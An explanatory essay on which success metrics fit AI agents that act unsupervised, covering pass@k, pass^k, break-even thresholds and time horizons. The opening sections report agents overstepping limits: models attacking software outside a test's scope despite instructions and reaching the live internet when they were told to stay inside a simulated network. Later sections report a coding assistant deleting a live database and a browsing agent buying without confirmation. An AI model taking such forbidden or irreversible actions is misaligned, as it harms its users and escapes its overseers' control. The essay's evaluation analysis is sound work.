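An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the scope of a simulated security exercise. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity.

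These rates are per run, so the chance of at least one attack rises with use. Over ten independent runs, that chance is about 48% at a rate of 6.3% and 97% at 29.2%. An organisation that uses an agent every day accumulates runs even if no attacker keeps trying.

These rates don't show how often the models would attack during ordinary work. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its test, so trouble was already likely in the situations it used. The models may also have noticed that they were in a simulation and behaved differently. Sol never asked for permission before attacking, but Astra often did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of those attacks.

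Other tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra's advantage over Sol is total in some of OpenAI's tests but only two- or threefold in more realistic ones. It argues that OpenAI trained away particular kinds of misbehaviour without removing the cause, and that the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. That last claim is too strong, since tests that tempt a model in different ways would also give different gaps. OpenAI cautions in the system card that an absence of observed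 failures does not establish reliability across settings. A rate of unwanted actions, and any forecast based on it, applies only to a particular model in a particular situation.

AISI also found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs of cyber tests where agents had access to the live internet but were supposed to stay inside a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol took two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs would give 16%, about twice the true share of affected runs (8%), because an agent that overstepped once often did so again in the same run.

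The runs may also have shared a cause. OpenAI notes that the instructions did not tell the agents what internet use was allowed, which AISI considers a possible contributing factor. If so, clearer instructions could lower the rate across all later runs.

The 48% forecast depends on whether the ten runs repeat one situation or cover ten different ones. Suppose 6.3% of situations always provoke an attack and the others never do. Ten runs in one randomly chosen situation then have a 6.3% chance of including an attack, and further repeats don't change that, while ten runs in ten different situations have a 48% chance. An agent with varied work is therefore more likely to meet a situation it handles badly.

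### When attempts are costly, detectable or limited

The main objection to many-attempt scores is that they leave out the cost of each attempt and the consequences of failure. Real attackers have limited budgets, and a failed break-in can alert the victim, who may then fix the vulnerability.

Cost is the weakest part of this objection. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for one cyber-range attempt of 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 an attempt, an attacker with a 30% chance each time would spend about $280 on average to succeed once. The price of one Opus attempt buys 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model. If that model had only a 1% chance each time, at least one of the 71 attempts would succeed about half the time, though repeated attempts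 would not help if its chance were zero.

Detection matters much more, and AISI's early ranges left it out. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and a model loses nothing by setting off alerts. Suppose instead that after each failed attempt, defenders shut the attacker out for good with probability d. If p is the chance of success per attempt and the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance that he eventually gets in is

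p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Success per attempt (p) | d = 0 | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An attacker who succeeds on 30% of attempts is certain to succeed eventually if he can keep trying. If defenders catch half of his failures and stop him when they do, his chance falls to 46%, so a pass@10 of 97% would greatly overstate the risk to them. Defenders reduce the risk much less when an attacker succeeds on 90% of attempts, because he rarely fails and gives them few chances to react. The formula also assumes that defenders react only after a failure. If they can interrupt an attack in progress, they also lower p, the success rate per attempt.

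Newer models may be moving towards the bottom row. In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a harder range with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). For models that succeed this often, counting success over ten attempts gives nearly the same result as counting it over one.

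But Zero Energy doesn't show what p would be against a defended company. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models more initial access than intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

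Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable but warns that detection helps only if defenders react in time. The NCSC advises organisations to continuously monitor any system that must stay exposed to the internet. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, short enough to fit into one night.

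A limit on attempts against one target also doesn't limit the number of targets. If every company shuts an attacker out after one failure, he can still try a hundred companies, and with a 2% chance at each, he has an 87% chance of getting into at least one. The model's developer can impose a broader limit by suspending his account, but only if the model runs on the developer's servers. The NCSC expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to have similar capability in 2027.

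A many-attempt score from an undefended range therefore overstates the risk to one well-monitored company, but a government concerned with all the companies in a country would underestimate the risk if it relied on the single-attempt score.

The objection is weaker for an agent's unwanted actions, because nobody has to decide that another attempt is worth the cost or the risk of discovery. An operator who notices the first such action can prevent a second by no longer using the agent, but lowering the chance of the first requires safeguards that act before it takes effect.

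## Which metric fits an agent that gets one unsupervised try?

When an agent works alone, its result takes effect before anyone has looked at it. The success rate that best predicts how this will turn out depends on four questions about the job:

- Can a person or a program check the result before it takes effect?
- Can the user undo a failed attempt?
- Who selects the result if the agent makes several attempts?
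- How often will the same task recur?

### A code change, a nightly job, a refund and a payment

The table applies these questions to four jobs that a company might give to an agent.

| Job | Check before it takes effect | Undoing a failure | Selector | Recurrence | Metric that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed code change | Yes, by tests and a reviewer | Easy | The reviewer | Rare | Pass@1 for one patch, best-of-n for several |
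| Nightly sales report | Partly, by automatic checks | Easy, by running the job again | The automatic checks | Every night | Pass^k for this one job |
| Customer refund | No | Possible but awkward | Nobody | Similar requests every day | Pass@1 on the company's own requests, and pass^k for each type of request |
| Irreversible payment | No | Impossible | Nobody | Perhaps never | Success probability for this kind of payment, compared with a break-even point |

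A reviewer loses some time on each bad patch. If the agent offers one patch at a time and half of them are good, she reads two on average for each one she accepts. Rabanser and colleagues think this kind of review explains why coding assistants spread so widely despite their imperfect reliability.

A check and a second attempt can make the nightly report much more reliable. If the agent prepares it correctly on 90% of nights, it has a 12% chance of getting through 20 nights without an error. Suppose a program recognises every bad report and lets the agent try once more from the same data. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of ending a night with a bad report falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance of 20 nights without one rises to 82%.

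For refunds, the company mainly wants to know how many requests the agent will get wrong. If 1,000 different requests arrive in a month and the agent handles 95% of them correctly on average, it will get about 50 wrong. Pass@1 is enough to calculate this total, because the total is the same whether the failures come from a few kinds of request or from every kind.

Pass^k matters when two customers make the same request. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. At that rate, two customers in the same situation would get different answers 48% of the time, and the airline could face complaints or legal claims.

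A job's place in the table also depends on what the agent is able to do, which may go well beyond what the user asked for. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. A code change is easy to undo only if the agent can't reach the live database while making it.

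### Why parallel attempts need a copy of the environment

In tests, evaluators can keep parallel attempts separate by giving each one its own copy of everything the agent can change. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave agents 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and copied the task's files into a temporary folder for every attempt. The research tasks used live web search, which causes no conflict between attempts as long as the agents only read what they find.

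A company can run several coding attempts on separate copies of the code, but it can't copy a customer's bank account. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of paying a refund correctly and otherwise pays nothing. If it made three independent attempts in parallel on a live account, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, which is the agent's pass@3. But the customer would receive exactly one refund only 19% of the time, compared with 70% for a single attempt, and would receive two or three refunds 78% of the time.

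A company cannot recall an email that a customer has read, or hold the same conversation with her five times and keep the best one. τ-bench and Thinkingbox can repeat conversations because the customer is simulated and every attempt starts from the same database. A pass@k score on these benchmarks therefore depends on retries that a company with real customers cannot make.

Retrying after a failure has the same difficulty. Many failed attempts on Thinkingbox left unwanted changes in the records, so a second attempt on a live system would often start from a worse position.

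A company can recover some of the benefit of parallel attempts by having the agent draft, say, five replies or propose five payments, then using a selector to choose the only one that is sent. This works for jobs where the agent can gather all the facts first. It works less well if the agent must ask the customer a question, or change something and see what happens, before deciding what to do next. The final action can also fail on the live system even if the draft was correct.

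### The dispute over pass^k for single tries

Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) propose a common format for testing agents in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*. They argue that pass^k is the "mathematically appropriate metric" because businesses expect agents to work "on the first attempt without supervision".

That conclusion doesn't follow, as their own example shows. They describe an agent that scores 97% on pass@3 and about 34% on pass^3. The simplest agent with these scores has a 70% chance of success on every task, since 1 − 0.3^3 is 97.3% and 0.7^3 is 34.3%. A business that gives this agent one job therefore has a 70% chance of getting a correct result. Pass@3 overstates that chance by 27 percentage points, and pass^3 understates it by 36.

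Pass@1, measured on the tasks an agent meets in use, is by definition its average chance of succeeding on a single try. Pass^k measures the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, but a person who hands over a job once gets only one attempt.

The case for pass^k is stronger for an operator who will run an agent for months. El Filali and Bedar compare agents to aircraft, which people trust for flying repeatedly rather than once. They argue that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average looks strong. Anthropic similarly advises using pass^k for customer-facing agents.

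In engineering, reliability means performing an intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026). This definition accommodates both positions, because pass@1 on jobs of the same kind measures reliability when the period is one job, and pass^k measures it when the period is a month of identical nightly jobs.

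Pass^k can still help with a single try, because it shows which tasks an agent does reliably. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass@1, but Astra had far more tasks that it solved on every attempt. That is a good reason to choose Astra, but only if the user can tell that a job resembles one of those tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with more autonomy should have to be more reliable. They suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to live use, much as aircraft must pass certification. This is sensible, but it leaves open how high the minimum should be for a particular job.

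### The break-even point

The costs of the job supply that minimum. Let V be the value of a success and C the cost of a failure, both compared with leaving the job undone. The expected value of letting the agent act is

pV − (1 − p)C

which is positive only when

p > C / (V + C)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the agent needs a success probability above 50% for a single try to be worthwhile on average. If a failure does nine times as much harm, the agent needs more than 90%, and if it does 99 times as much, more than 99%.

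The agent needs a higher success rate, p, if a person could do the job instead. Suppose a success is worth $100, a failure costs $900, and a person would do the job correctly for $40, leaving a gain of $60. The agent's expected gain exceeds $60 only if p is above 96%.

A benchmark average doesn't show which tasks an agent completes often enough to be worth attempting. The table compares three invented agents on 100 tasks where a success earns one point and a failure loses nine, so an agent needs a 90% success rate to break even.

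| Agent | Stronger tasks | Weaker tasks | Pass@1 | Result if it does all 100 | Result if it does only the stronger tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 at 92% | None | 92% | +20 | +20 |
| Y | 80 at 99% | 20 at 64% | 92% | +20 | +72 |
| Z | 70 at 99% | 30 at 52% | 85% | −51 | +63 |

Agents X and Y have the same pass@1 and earn the same if they do every task. But Y loses an average of 2.6 points on each of its weaker tasks, which cancels most of what it earns on the rest. Agent Z's pass@1 is below the break-even point, so a company that judged it by pass@1 alone would reject it. Z would still earn three times as much as X if the company gave it only the right 70 tasks.

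Claude Opus 5 has a pass@1 of 66.5% on Thinkingbox, so with the same payoffs, delegating every task to it would lose about 2.4 points per task. But the 241 tasks that it solved in all 20 attempts might well be worth delegating.

But twenty successes in a row do not prove that. To rule out a success probability of 90% or less at the usual 5% error level, an evaluator needs 29 successes in a row on that task. Ruling out 99% or less takes 299. An evaluator who tests hundreds of tasks and keeps the ones with perfect records needs even more, because the agent will get perfect records by luck on some tasks where it is less reliable.

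Repeated testing soon becomes impractical for jobs where failure would be disastrous. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. Showing through testing alone that an agent meets this standard would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure.

Reducing the cost of a failure is usually easier than making the agent more reliable. If an agent saves $20 of staff time on each payment and a mistake would cost $1,980, it needs to be right more than 99% of the time. If a spending limit reduces the worst loss to $180, the threshold falls to 90%. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent as little authority as an unknown piece of software, and enforcing the limits through permissions and checks that the agent can't switch off. They also say some actions should always wait for a person's confirmation.

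### What an agent's own confidence could add

A company that can't tell in advance which tasks the agent does well could have the agent state its confidence on each one. The company would let the agent act when that confidence is above the break-even point and pass the other jobs to a person.

For this to work, the confidence scores must be calibrated, meaning that tasks rated at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. They must also discriminate, meaning that successes tend to get higher scores than failures. If agent Y reported 92% confidence on every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone find the 20 weak tasks.

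Confidence scores can be valuable even if they sort tasks imperfectly. Suppose Y uses its scores to hold back 90% of its weaker tasks but also mistakenly holds back 10% of its stronger ones. It then attempts 72 stronger tasks and two weaker ones and earns about 60 points. That is less than the 72 points it would earn with perfect sorting, but three times what it earns by attempting every task.

Agents' actual confidence scores may not separate successes from failures this well. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, calibration improved more consistently than discrimination. Calibration is also easier to correct without changing the agent. If jobs rated at 95% succeed only 80% of the time, a company can treat every 95% as 80%, but if successes and failures get the same scores, adjusting those scores won't separate them.

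In these tests, the agents rated their confidence after finishing the task, which is too late for an irreversible payment. The agent would have to prepare the payment, rate its confidence, and then wait while another program decides whether to release the payment.

When agents may decline tasks, success rate alone no longer ranks them correctly. Pan and colleagues argue that an agent behaves reliably when it recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. Most benchmarks would record this as a failure, unless handing over is the correct answer to the task. Suppose one agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, hands 18 to a person and gets two wrong, while another solves 88 and gets 12 wrong. If each success earns one point, each wrong answer loses nine and each handover scores zero, the first agent scores 62 and the second −20, although the second has the higher pass@1. A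 company choosing between them needs the evaluator to report the rates of success, wrong action and handover.

### How a stricter bar shortens the jobs an agent can take

A company can also reduce the risk by giving an agent shorter jobs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates an agent's time horizons by plotting its success rate against the time that people need for each task and fitting a curve. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. If a company loses as much from a failure as it gains from a success, it breaks even at the 50% horizon, and longer jobs aren't worth delegating. If it loses four times as much as it gains, it breaks even at the 80% horizon.

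METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was wider in METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, which were 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% and 27 minutes for 80%, a ratio of almost eleven. METR also said in the 2025 paper that its data were too limited to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%.

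Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success rates fall as tasks get longer. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the success probability. A task might behave like this if it consists of many steps in a row and the agent cannot recover from a mistake in any of them.

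Under this model, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the model gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, not far from the measured 15. For Opus 4.5, it gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate.

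Ord also calculated how long users would have to wait for higher reliability. If horizons double every seven months, agents' 80% horizon reaches a given task length about a year after their 50% horizon does, and their 99% horizon reaches it about four years after. Faster doubling would shorten these delays in proportion.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds a shape parameter, a, to Ord's model, so that the horizon for a success rate q is

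T_q = T_50 × (ln q / ln 0.5)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the failure rate is constant. Hamilton's estimates of a were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, which means the apparent failure rate falls as tasks get longer. With the same 50% horizon, an agent would then do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, but worse on short ones. The table applies both versions to a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

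| Required success rate | Cost of a failure at break-even | Horizon at a constant failure rate | Horizon with a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal to the value of a success | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 4 times | 93 min | 44 min |
| 90% | 9 times | 44 min | 13 min |
| 99% | 99 times | 4 min | 15 seconds |

METR's estimate of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 is lower than both figures for 80%. Ord had expected the model to have an unusually low shape parameter, which would explain this, but Hamilton's estimate for it was close to the others. Ord is puzzled and suggests that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

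The bottom row is even less certain. Hamilton found that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Ord leans towards the Weibull curve but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. A company that loses 99 times as much from a failure as it gains from a success therefore cannot use any of these curves to determine a safe task length.

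### Why length alone does not settle the question

As Ord noted in 2025, an agent's failure rate can seem to fall during a task without the agent becoming more reliable, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half its tasks and four hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks. About 55% of attempts seem to fail in the first hour and only 21% of the remaining ones in the second, although the failure rate is constant within every task.

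Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help, given further assumptions. Zhao analyzed such attempts in METR's records and found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data, the rate appears to rise. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human working times. Zhao also has to assume that a long task behaves like a shorter one continued, which these records cannot test.

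For someone with a single job, the differences between tasks matter more than the cause of the decline. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data ended the same way every time, whereas about 60% would have if the results had not depended on the particular task. An 80% success rate at a given task length can therefore largely reflect a mix of tasks the agent always solves and tasks it never solves.

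Zhao also cites work by Moss, who let each task have its own difficulty and found that this moved the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. METR's curve averages over all tasks of a given length, while Moss's describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. The average is the safer guide for a user who knows only how long a job would take a person. A user with good reason to think the job is typical can use Moss's curve.

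Khanal and colleagues tested how success changes with task length by running ten open-weight models three times on tasks in four length categories. Average pass@1 was 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer ones. Good results on short tasks did not guarantee good results on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks, at 95%, but fell to 67% on the longest, while three other models stayed at about 80% or above.

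They conclude that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the shortest tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would solve 33% of the tasks lasting 30 minutes to two hours, which have four times as many steps, but it solved only 22%. But this conclusion depends on measuring length in steps. Ord's model uses human working time, and by that measure these tasks are at least six times as long as the shortest ones. A constant failure rate would then predict 19% success at six times the length and less than 2% at 15 times, so Qwen3 30B did better than predicted.

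The type of task mattered as much as its length. On software tasks, the average share of the work that agents completed correctly fell from 90% in the shortest category to 44% in the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 74% to 71%. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to the length of document tasks an agent can handle alone.
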